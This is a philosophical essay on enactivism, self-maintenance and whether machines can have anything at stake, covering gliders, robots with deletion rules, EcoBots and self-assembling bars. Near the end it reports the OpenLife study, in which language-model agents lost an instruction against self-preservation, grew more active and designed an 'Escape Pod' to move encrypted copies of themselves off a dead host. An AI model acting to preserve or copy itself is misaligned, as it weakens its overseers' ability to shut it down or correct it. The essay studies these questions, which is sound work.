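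*Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* (Rider, 2024) defends closure against the philosopher Justin Garson's objection that organizational accounts give functions to far too many things. Garson imagined a gas leak that keeps itself going by knocking out every scientist who tries to seal it. He also pointed to panic disorder, in which each attack leaves a person more nervous and so more likely to have another. Rider replies that Garson oversimplifies the theory, and that scientists should judge closure as a general model, by how well it guides research such as work on the growth of breast tissue. On this view, a few odd cases do little harm because models always leave things out. That seems a fair defence of closure as biology, but a model can predict very well how tissue grows without implying that anything is good for the tissue.

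### Maturana's reading without purpose

Varela came to think that autopoiesis implied purpose, but Maturana never did. Villalobos and Ward contrast Maturana's reading with Thompson's, which draws on Jonas. Both readings start from the same facts about organisms. Maturana sees an organism as a natural system like any other, and thinks goals and values belong to an observer's description of it. Thompson thinks the organism's circular organization gives it a point of view from which its surroundings mean something.

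Thompson calls organisms self-determining and contrasts them with cash machines, which people control from outside. Maturana held that every physical system is self-determining in the relevant sense. Pressing a button on a washing machine triggers a wash, but the machine's structure determines what happens next. The same is true of a cell that meets a sugar molecule, so this kind of self-determination can't be what gives the cell a point of view.

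Villalobos and Ward then consider the circle in which what an animal senses affects how it moves, and how it moves affects what it senses. Thompson agrees with Maturana that this circle has no natural starting point. Villalobos and Ward compare it to a drawing of a circle, which, unlike an arrow, doesn't point anywhere. An observer may describe the animal as directed at its surroundings, but the circle gives no more reason to say this than that the surroundings are directed at the animal.

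Thompson could reply that organisms respond selectively, since a bacterium reacts to sugar and ignores much else. But nonliving things can be selective too. A flame depends on oxygen but not on argon, and hot water takes up material from tea leaves but not from the bag. Perhaps circularity and selectivity together produce a point of view, although neither does alone. Villalobos and Ward answer that enactivists need to explain how the combination could do this.

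Villalobos and Ward's argument works well against the claim that a loop of sensing and moving creates meaning. It is weaker against the enactivist case as a whole, because they mention adaptivity but set it aside, and say little about the danger that a living system will fall apart. An enactivist can say that this danger gives a living process its direction, since the process can run down and acts against running down. But a flame can also go out, and its heat helps keep it burning. The enactivist therefore has to return to closure and regulation, which still don't show that a system benefits from continuing. Villalobos and Ward allow that the enactivist view may have other grounds.

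One such ground is our own experience. Jonas thought that we recognize purpose in other living things because we are alive ourselves and know from the inside what it is to need something. Sachs reports that Villalobos and Ward reject this elsewhere as anthropomorphism. Even if it isn't anthropomorphism, we can't tell from our own case whether metabolism or a working brain makes things matter, because each of us has both.

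### Whether a living cell can be wrong

Another group of critics asks whether self-maintenance leaves any room for error. Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015), in *Enactivism, action and normativity*, draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 996, 998, 1000, 1004. This is a mistake only if there is a standard apart from what the pupil feels inclined to write. If whatever the pupil did counted as following the rule, the word "correct" would have no use. Wittgenstein looked for the standard in the shared practice of people who teach and correct one another.

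Every living cell meets a norm that requires only continued existence. Heras-Escribano, Noble and Pinedo García (2013) state this result in their title, *The only wrong cell is the dead one*. They suggest that dispositions can explain some living processes better than norms can. Salt, for example, has a disposition to dissolve in water, but nobody thinks a grain that stays dry has failed at anything.

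Adaptivity seems to add the missing possibility of error, but it doesn't explain why approaching the limit of viability counts as an error. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. If a bacterium does this while its reserves are falling, an enactivist will say that it is making a mistake while still alive, because it is getting closer to the limit of its viability. But a sugar lump in hot tea is also getting closer to the limit of its existence, and it isn't making a mistake. Approaching a limit is an error only if the thing was supposed to stay away from it, which is what the enactivist has to establish.

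The critics' own alternative has an implausible consequence. Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo (2016), in *Are affordances normative?*, hold that the opportunities for action a place offers an animal have a standard of correctness only within social practices. If all norms worked like this, a cat that misjudged a jump to a shelf and fell would have made no mistake until a person judged it. But the cat was trying to reach the shelf, and that aim seems enough to make the fall a failure. The example doesn't support survival as the standard, though, because the cat's aim was to reach the shelf, not to stay alive.

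### Where value and survival part

Basl and Sandler distinguish having an interest, as a maple does in sunlight, from taking an interest. If "good for" means only what it means for the maple, closure may well be enough, and the dispute over flames is about how far beyond plants that sense applies. But the enactivist argument depends on the stronger claim that things matter to the system, as do engineers' hopes for machines that care. In many human and animal cases, what aids survival differs from what has value.

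In some species of spider, the young eat their mother, and she does nothing to stop them. Like the salmon's urge to swim upstream, this is awkward for theorists who explain a trait by its contribution to the organization that maintains it. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) discusses functions that span generations. If the relevant organization includes both the mother and her young, being eaten helps to maintain it. But being eaten kills her, so we can no longer infer what is good for her from what maintains that organization.

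A father who dies trying to save his child from a burning house suffers a terrible loss, which is why people call his death a sacrifice. His choice doesn't show that survival is worthless, only that something can matter more to him than anything his own survival requires. People often make smaller sacrifices for art. A novelist may give up sleep and a steady income for years to finish a book that does nothing to keep her alive.

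Suicide is harder to interpret. An enactivist can say that a suicidal person is making a mistake, and this is often true, since many people who come through such a crisis are glad to be alive. But suicide would have been a mistake because of the life they go on to have, with the people and pleasures in it, and not because their cells would have stopped repairing themselves.

The clearest case is a life that others prolong against its owner's will. Suppose a patient with a painful terminal illness develops pneumonia and refuses antibiotics, with a clear mind and for settled reasons. The doctors ignore the refusal and cure the pneumonia. The patient's body now maintains itself better than before, without a machine, and every process that enactivists describe is running well. Many people would still say the doctors made things worse for the patient. If they are right, something can keep a system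 in existence and still be bad for it.

### The reply that there are many norms

Enactivists can answer that metabolism is only the most basic source of norms. In *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, Mojica describes a version of this view in which agents also maintain a sensorimotor identity, which sets the norms of their behaviour, and a social identity, which sets social norms. On this view, the novelist is maintaining her identity as a writer, and the father is maintaining his identity as a parent. The patient who refuses treatment may be protecting an identity that the illness is destroying.

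The reply makes sense of many cases, but an enactivist still needs a way to say which identity counts when several conflict. A gang member's reputation brings on fights, and the fights keep up his reputation. Leaving the gang would end this self-maintaining social identity, but it may also be the best thing for him. Panic disorder maintains itself too, and people go to doctors to get rid of it. Self-maintenance can't determine which of these identities counts, because all of them maintain themselves.

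Mojica, who is sympathetic to enactivism, raises related doubts. If individuals are moved by their constitution to maintain themselves, it is unclear how norms that aren't about any individual could move them, or how they acquire habits that make no difference to what they are. Mojica proposes basing norms on meaning in action and practice instead, guided by Wittgenstein.

Enactivists who reply this way give up the original step from need to value in either case. If the further norms are independent of self-maintenance, then something other than self-maintenance can create value. If they are more self-maintenance, ranking them requires a further standard. Enactivists can still hold that only a living thing could have any of these norms. That is a claim about what value requires, and it might be true even though survival doesn't determine what is valuable. But they supported it largely by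 arguing that self-production, unlike feedback or a reward signal, is the right sort of thing to produce concern, and that argument is much weaker without the step from need to value.

### What follows for machines

Enactivists rank robot D above robot B because D's existence depends on its variables, while B's doesn't depend on its number. But if needing something doesn't make it good for the system, this difference alone can't settle whether either robot has anything at stake. Designed and biological variables are alike in this respect. Blood sugar doesn't matter to an animal merely because the animal would die without it, so we can't conclude that B's number doesn't matter to B merely because B would survive with the number at zero.

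The same problem applies to a designed variable. An engineer who connects B's number to its wheels, or gives it a battery, adds to the list of things the robot needs to work. Building robot D would add many more. None of these additions explains why going without what it needs would be bad for the robot.

Hunger is bad for a dog, most likely because the dog feels hungry or wants to eat. A machine that could feel or want in the same way might have something at stake even if it got its power from an overhead cable. If robot D couldn't, it would be more like a very elaborate flame. Perhaps only systems that produce themselves can feel or want anything, as Seth's work on the body suggests. That doesn't follow from a list of what a system needs to survive, so biologists and engineers would have to establish it by finding out how feeling arises.

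## Whether a machine's existence can be at stake

Enactivists could drop the claim that whatever a system needs is good for it and still hold that only a system whose existence is at risk has anything to lose. An engineer who believed them might then try to put robot B's existence at risk. The easiest way would be to add a line to its program that erases the program and every copy of it if "energy" reaches zero. B's existence would then depend on keeping "energy" above zero.

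### Deleting a program

Enactivists deny that this line gives B stakes, because somebody added it. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul distinguish extrinsic limits on a system's viability, which someone imposes from outside, from intrinsic limits, which arise from the system's own organization. The deletion rule is extrinsic. An engineer could remove it, or have the program erase itself at 50 or on a set date, and the rest of B would work as before.

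Biologists impose limits of this kind on simulated cells. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026) explain in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* that modellers usually take a cell's existence for granted and then add a condition for its death. In one simulation of *E. coli*, the cell dies when a hole in its membrane passes a certain size. But that threshold approximates a point at which real cells burst, while B's zero doesn't approximate anything.

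Enactivists also object that B's program doesn't decay on its own. A stored program can sit on a disk for years without doing anything to preserve itself. According to *Pregnant Agencies*, all systems that depend on a constant flow of energy tend to decay, but only living ones work against that decay.

A critic can answer the first objection by pointing to cells that carry their own deletion rule. In apoptosis, a regulated form of cell death, a signal activates enzymes that digest the cell from within. Evolution added this machinery, and a drug that blocks the enzymes can save some cells, but the others still die. So a removable rule can cause a real death. This doesn't show that the rule gives the cell something to lose, because the cell could already die of hunger. Adding a way to destroy a thing, such as strapping a bomb to a filing cabinet, doesn't make the thing's existence matter to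 it.

The critic can also say that a running program decays without upkeep. An ordinary memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the hardware has to rewrite every bit many times a second. This is a good reply to the claim that software is permanent, but the hardware does all of the rewriting, whether B's number is 100 or 3. B's program would be more like a cell if its actions helped keep the memory powered.

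### Restarts and backups

Froese and Ziemke thought robot C had nothing to lose because it merely rests when its battery is flat. By that standard, some animals have nothing to lose either. McShaffrey and colleagues note that dormant organisms can revive after their metabolism has almost stopped. Tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss, can dry out, stay inert for years and start moving again when it rains. An enactivist can reply that an active tardigrade dies if it runs out of food, whereas C can run out of charge any number of times. That is a fair reply, but an enactivist who makes it can no longer hold that anything that can be restarted has nothing to lose.

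Needing outside help to restart doesn't seem to determine whether an agent has something at stake. A swimmer whose heart has stopped will live only if somebody on the beach knows what to do, and the swimmer plainly has a stake in whether they do it. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent mortal only if no outside reset can bring it back. This definition is useful for engineers, but it doesn't reliably identify which agents have something to lose. A robot with a flat battery in a locked warehouse may never run again, although anyone with a key and a charger could restart it.

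Backups raise a different problem, because they can replace a program that has been erased. Suppose an engineer copies B's program every midnight, and the program erases itself at six in the evening. When the engineer restores the copy, B has lost 18 hours of learning, which looks more like amnesia than death. But suppose the engineer had started the copy on a second robot at noon. The two robots learned different things for six hours before the first erased itself. B is gone if "B" means the first running robot, but has again lost only 18 hours of learning if "B" means the program that both robots shared.

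A copy can save B only if B's program is separable from its hardware. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) associates desire and value with "mortal" computation, in which a system's thinking is inseparable from its physical processes. A machine that computes this way would have no separate program to copy.

### Three kinds of fragility

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, split precariousness into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. Roughly, these mean the following:

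- A system has systemic fragility if it can fall apart into the material from which it formed.
- It has processual fragility if its processes would stop without one another's support.
- It has thermodynamic fragility if its parts decay without a supply of energy and matter.

Their example is a glider in the Game of Life, a program by the mathematician John Conway in which each square of a grid is either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five "on" squares that rebuilds itself every four steps, one square further along a diagonal.

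The glider has systemic fragility, since a collision can destroy it while the grid and the rules remain. It also has processual fragility, because each square's state depends on its neighbours, and if someone turns off one of the five squares, the pattern stops being a glider. It has thermodynamic fragility at most by analogy. A square with too few neighbours goes off, which resembles decay, but keeping a square on takes no energy within the game. The computer running the game needs electricity, but the glider does nothing to supply it.

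Beer and Di Paolo argue that each kind of fragility depends on what a system's definition includes and what must emerge and maintain itself. The Game of Life's definition includes the grid and the rules, and gliders emerge. In robot B, the engineer builds in the program, so the program persists whatever the number's value, unless someone adds a deletion rule.

Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul used the glider to derive an intrinsic limit exactly, which they believe nobody had done before. They described the glider as a network of 352 processes with 5,912 dependencies between them, then used the network to work out every set of surroundings the glider can survive. They counted arrangements of a block of 78 squares, which is enough to hold a glider and everything that can affect it over the next step. About 144 quadrillion arrangements have a glider at the centre, and the glider lasts to the next step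 in only about 1 in 786 of them. Nobody wrote this limit into the game's program, which doesn't refer to gliders at all.

This result matters for simulated agents because many people's first objection to the deletion case is that B is only software. The glider is only software too, but its limit is intrinsic. It is a pattern that really forms and breaks up in a running computer, not a simulation of something else that might die. By contrast, Chen and Chen's simulated agent, which stops when its health points run out, has only the kind of limit that B's deletion rule provides.

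*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* describes a more lifelike case, growing neural cellular automata. In these programs, every cell of a grid runs the same small neural network, and together the cells grow and maintain a shape. The shape persists through constant small changes, even when it looks still. When the experimenters suppressed small updates, the shape recovered less well from damage. This is a good software analogue of processual fragility, although designers usually train the network to produce a shape they have chosen.

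None of this shows that a collision is bad for a glider. A glider doesn't regulate itself, so it lacks the adaptivity that enactivists require, and the doubts about candle flames apply to it too. Even whether it has died is partly a matter of convention. Beer and colleagues count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organization, but acknowledge that an observer could instead count one that immediately re-forms as having survived, which would move the boundary they calculated. The same question about what counts as survival arises with backups.

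### Scrambling what a system knows

The physicists Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert offer a way to measure how much a system's persistence depends on what it knows. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, start from the fact that a system's state often correlates with its surroundings in ways that make no difference to it. To find the correlations that do, they imagine scrambling them and seeing whether the system lasts less well. The value of the information is

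$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}$$

where V is the system's viability after a chosen period.

Some birds hide food around a forest and remember where. If an experimenter moved each bird to a random forest, its memories would be useless and it would be more likely to die within the year, so its information has a high value. Rocks moved to different fields would crumble no faster. A hurricane depends on the heat of the sea, but if it were moved to another stretch of warm sea under cool air, it would be about as strong an hour later. The test therefore distinguishes hurricanes from birds, which a list of what each needs to survive doesn't do. The value of information can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it would do better if its information were random.

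Robots B and C can take the same test. Suppose there are 100 robots of each kind, each in its own building with its own map of the way to the dock, and an experimenter swaps the maps at random. Viability here is the share of robots still running a day later. The numbers are invented:

| Robot | Running with its own map | Running with another robot's map | Value of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 99% | 99% | 0 |
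| B with the deletion rule | 95% | 20% | 0.75 |
| C | 95% | 20% | 0.75 |

The swap makes no difference to an ordinary B, which gets its power from a cable. It ruins most of the C robots, whose batteries go flat before they find the dock, but it is just as harmful to B with the deletion rule. The test shows that the robot's persistence depends on its map, but not whether that dependence comes from a battery or from a line of code that somebody added.

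The result also depends on how the experimenter defines viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's framework allows it to be defined as the share of robots still running, but they mainly use low entropy. Entropy is high when a system could be in any of many states, and a living thing has to stay within a tiny fraction of its possible arrangements. By one estimate, only about one in 2 to the power of 46 million possible arrangements of an *E. coli* cell's atoms makes a living cell.

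By this measure, C's map is worth almost nothing over a day, because a robot with a flat battery, like the rock, remains an orderly arrangement of gears and wires for years. Robot D would fall apart without supplies, so its map would keep much of its value. Choosing between the two measures therefore means siding either with advocates of engineered vulnerability, who care whether the machine still works, or with enactivists, who care whether it still exists.

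Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function. They reply that the function should at least apply to any physical system, unlike a goal that someone invents for one machine, and that it may be derivable from how the system and its surroundings behave. The glider's boundary is derived in roughly that way, though for a very simple system. The scientist also chooses the period. Over one minute, no battery would run out, so even C's map would have no value.

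The method is more helpful for finding out which information a system uses. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a system that has 1 bit of information about which of two places holds its food, and another 1,000 bits about its surroundings that don't affect its survival. An experimenter could isolate the 1 bit that does by scrambling as much information as possible without lowering the system's viability. If robot C followed a radio beacon and had no map, the experimenter would scramble the signal as it arrived. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a separate measure for this case. An engineer could use such tests to check whether a robot's self-monitoring helps it last longer, but not whether lasting longer is good for the robot.

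### Machines that partly keep themselves going

Several groups have built machines that depend on their own activity in more interesting ways than B does. The oldest of these projects is the EcoBot series, which includes the microbe-powered EcoBot-II that Froese and Ziemke discussed. Bacteria in its fuel cells release electrons as they break down food. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) reports that EcoBot-II ran for 12 days on insects while it moved towards light and sent a temperature reading about every 14 minutes.

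Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010), in *EcoBot-III*, designed its successor to collect food and water, digest the food and expel the waste. According to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, an artificial stomach turned flies or partly treated sewage into a soup, which a pump sent to 48 fuel cells. The bacteria and the pump therefore depended on each other, for food and power respectively. The robot ran for seven days on sludge, until a mechanical failure required human help.

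This loop of pump and bacteria gives EcoBot-III some processual fragility. The bacteria have all the thermodynamic fragility of living cells, while the plastic and metal have almost none. The failure shows how limited the loop was, since the robot could not use its electricity to repair a broken mechanism. If the bacteria die, the machine remains intact and can take a new colony, so only the parts that were already alive could really die.

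Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, worked on the robot's body rather than its energy supply. Their basic part is a bar with its own batteries and a magnet at each end, which crawls by stretching from 28 to 43 centimetres and contracting again. They call a process robot metabolism if the robot grows by its own abilities, helped only by robots made of the same parts, and takes in only energy and such parts.

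In Wyder and colleagues' main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined up and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it over 66.5% faster down a slope. In another experiment, it shed a "dead" bar and replaced it with one it had found. The bars are programmed to contract and let go when their power runs low, which the researchers compare to apoptosis.

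However, people controlled the bars from a keyboard in every physical experiment. To find out what the bars might do without an operator, Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes with random commands. The flat shape that precedes the tetrahedron appeared in 44.3% of the runs, but the tetrahedron never did. They expect more runs would have produced one. Even if one had formed, the robot would not have been acting to preserve itself.

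The tetrahedron has systemic fragility because it can break into separate bars, though some structures that broke up in a fall did reassemble. It has little processual fragility because its magnets hold the shape without any activity, and a bar that comes loose can crawl away on its own batteries. An enzyme outside its cell, by contrast, has no metabolism to replace it. The robot's batteries do run down, and it copes by finding fresh bars. It can therefore replace its parts, as a living thing does, but it can't produce them. People must build each bar from more than $200 worth of materials.

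In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six language-model agents on the internet for about twelve weeks. Each call to the model costs money, and the system treats an agent as dead when its budget runs out. The model behind each agent retains nothing between sessions, so the agent writes files about its experiences and identity, and the system gives these files to the model at the start of the next session.

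The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to sustain itself before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers gave each agent $15 a day to keep it running. In mid-June one agent, sami, sold a book of its own essays to a stranger for $5, the first money any of them had earned outside a task the researchers had set. Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the agents and partly to an internet whose phone checks and sign-up forms are designed for human users.

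The agents also became much more active without prompting. This is weak evidence of a drive to survive, because in late April the researchers had removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which behavior emerged on its own and which the new description caused. They claim neither autopoiesis nor closure (the mutual dependence of a system's parts).

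OpenLife is closer to the deletion case than its vocabulary of metabolism suggests, though it isn't quite the same. Computation costs money, so the budget reflects a real expense, whereas B's zero reflects nothing real. But the people who pay the bill could let the balance go below zero, and the agent would run as before. An agent's files stay intact when its money runs out, so it lacks thermodynamic fragility. It has a weak form of processual fragility, because each session reads the files and rewrites them for the next, but the files stay as they are if the sessions stop. The agents also designed an "Escape Pod", a procedure by which the group confirms that an agent's host machine has died before an encrypted copy of the agent may move elsewhere. If this works, an agent can survive the death of its host.

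### Metabolism, body or pattern

Whether the Escape Pod would save anyone depends on what has to persist. The strictest answer is a metabolism. In 1999 the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three senses of metabolism. In the weakest, a thing metabolizes if it needs energy, so even a simulated creature qualifies. The second requires it to have its own store of energy, which some robots have. The third requires it to use energy to build and maintain its own body, and Boden thought this excluded both simulated creatures and robots not made of biochemical materials. Robot B meets only the weakest condition, and C meets the second. D builds and maintains its own body, but Boden would have doubted that a machine made of gears and wires could do this.

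Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, in *Strange (mental) machines*, use the name "bioenactivism" for the related view that the struggle to survive is the ultimate source of the mind, and they raise a difficulty for it. An adaptive organism is supposed to evaluate its own states, and it can do so only through some change in its structure. If that change must itself mean something to the organism, the organism has to evaluate it too, which requires another change, and so on. If the change can be blind mechanism, it is unclear why a robot couldn't have the same mechanism. A bioenactivist might answer that metabolism gives the evaluation its subject matter and needn't do the evaluating. That is a fair answer, but it implies that a machine that evaluates its states without a metabolism lacks only the subject matter, which a body that can wear out might supply.

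Some writers are therefore less strict about biology. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, acknowledges that artificial agents neither age nor die and that designers choose what counts as fitness in a simulation. But Sims thinks a machine may need only processes that function like those of living things. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that a group of people, or a person together with a device, can be an autonomous agent without being alive as a whole. These examples add little to the case for robots, because on Tomczyk's account the living members make such systems autonomous. Tomczyk still expects that an artificial autonomous system, if anyone builds one, will work like an organism without being biologically alive.

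Enactivists have also moved away from metabolism for practical reasons. Engineers have found it hard to build machines that physically produce themselves, so Kiverstein and colleagues turn instead to self-sustaining patterns of sensing and acting. They treat a way of behaving as the thing that persists.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, develop this option and avoid an obvious objection to it. A habit maintains itself much as a river deepens the bed that guides its water. They accept that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, which fits the case of smoking, a habit that persists at the smoker's expense. On their account, an identity requires a web of habits that depend on one another, so that each can help or harm the survival of the whole. They also explain error by how habits and goals within the web relate. In a well-known experiment,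 an infant who has repeatedly found a toy in one place watches someone hide it in another and still reaches for the first place. The infant's survival isn't in danger, but on their account the reach is a mistake because the infant's habits and goals no longer fit together.

Suppose robot C's skills faded without practice. Exploring would keep its map accurate, the map would let it dock, and docking would give it the charge to explore. If it stopped exploring for long enough, it would lose the other two skills. This web of skills would have processual fragility. It would also have systemic fragility, since the skills could break down into a jumble of untrained connections while the hardware remained intact. It needn't have any thermodynamic fragility of its own. OpenLife's agents come closer to such a web than the other machines do, because their system continually prunes and re-weights their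 memories, though most of what they have written would survive a year of inactivity.

The two answers differ on whether a backup can preserve what a machine has at stake. If the machine's existence depends on maintaining a metabolism or a body, copying its program doesn't save it, any more than a detailed description of a dog would save the dog. If the machine is a web of habits, a good copy preserves nearly everything that was at risk. An engineer who accepted the habit view and wanted a robot with something to lose would therefore have to stop making backups, which is a strange requirement because the robot works the same with or without them. Bioenactivists don't face this problem, but no one has yet built a robot that meets their criteria.
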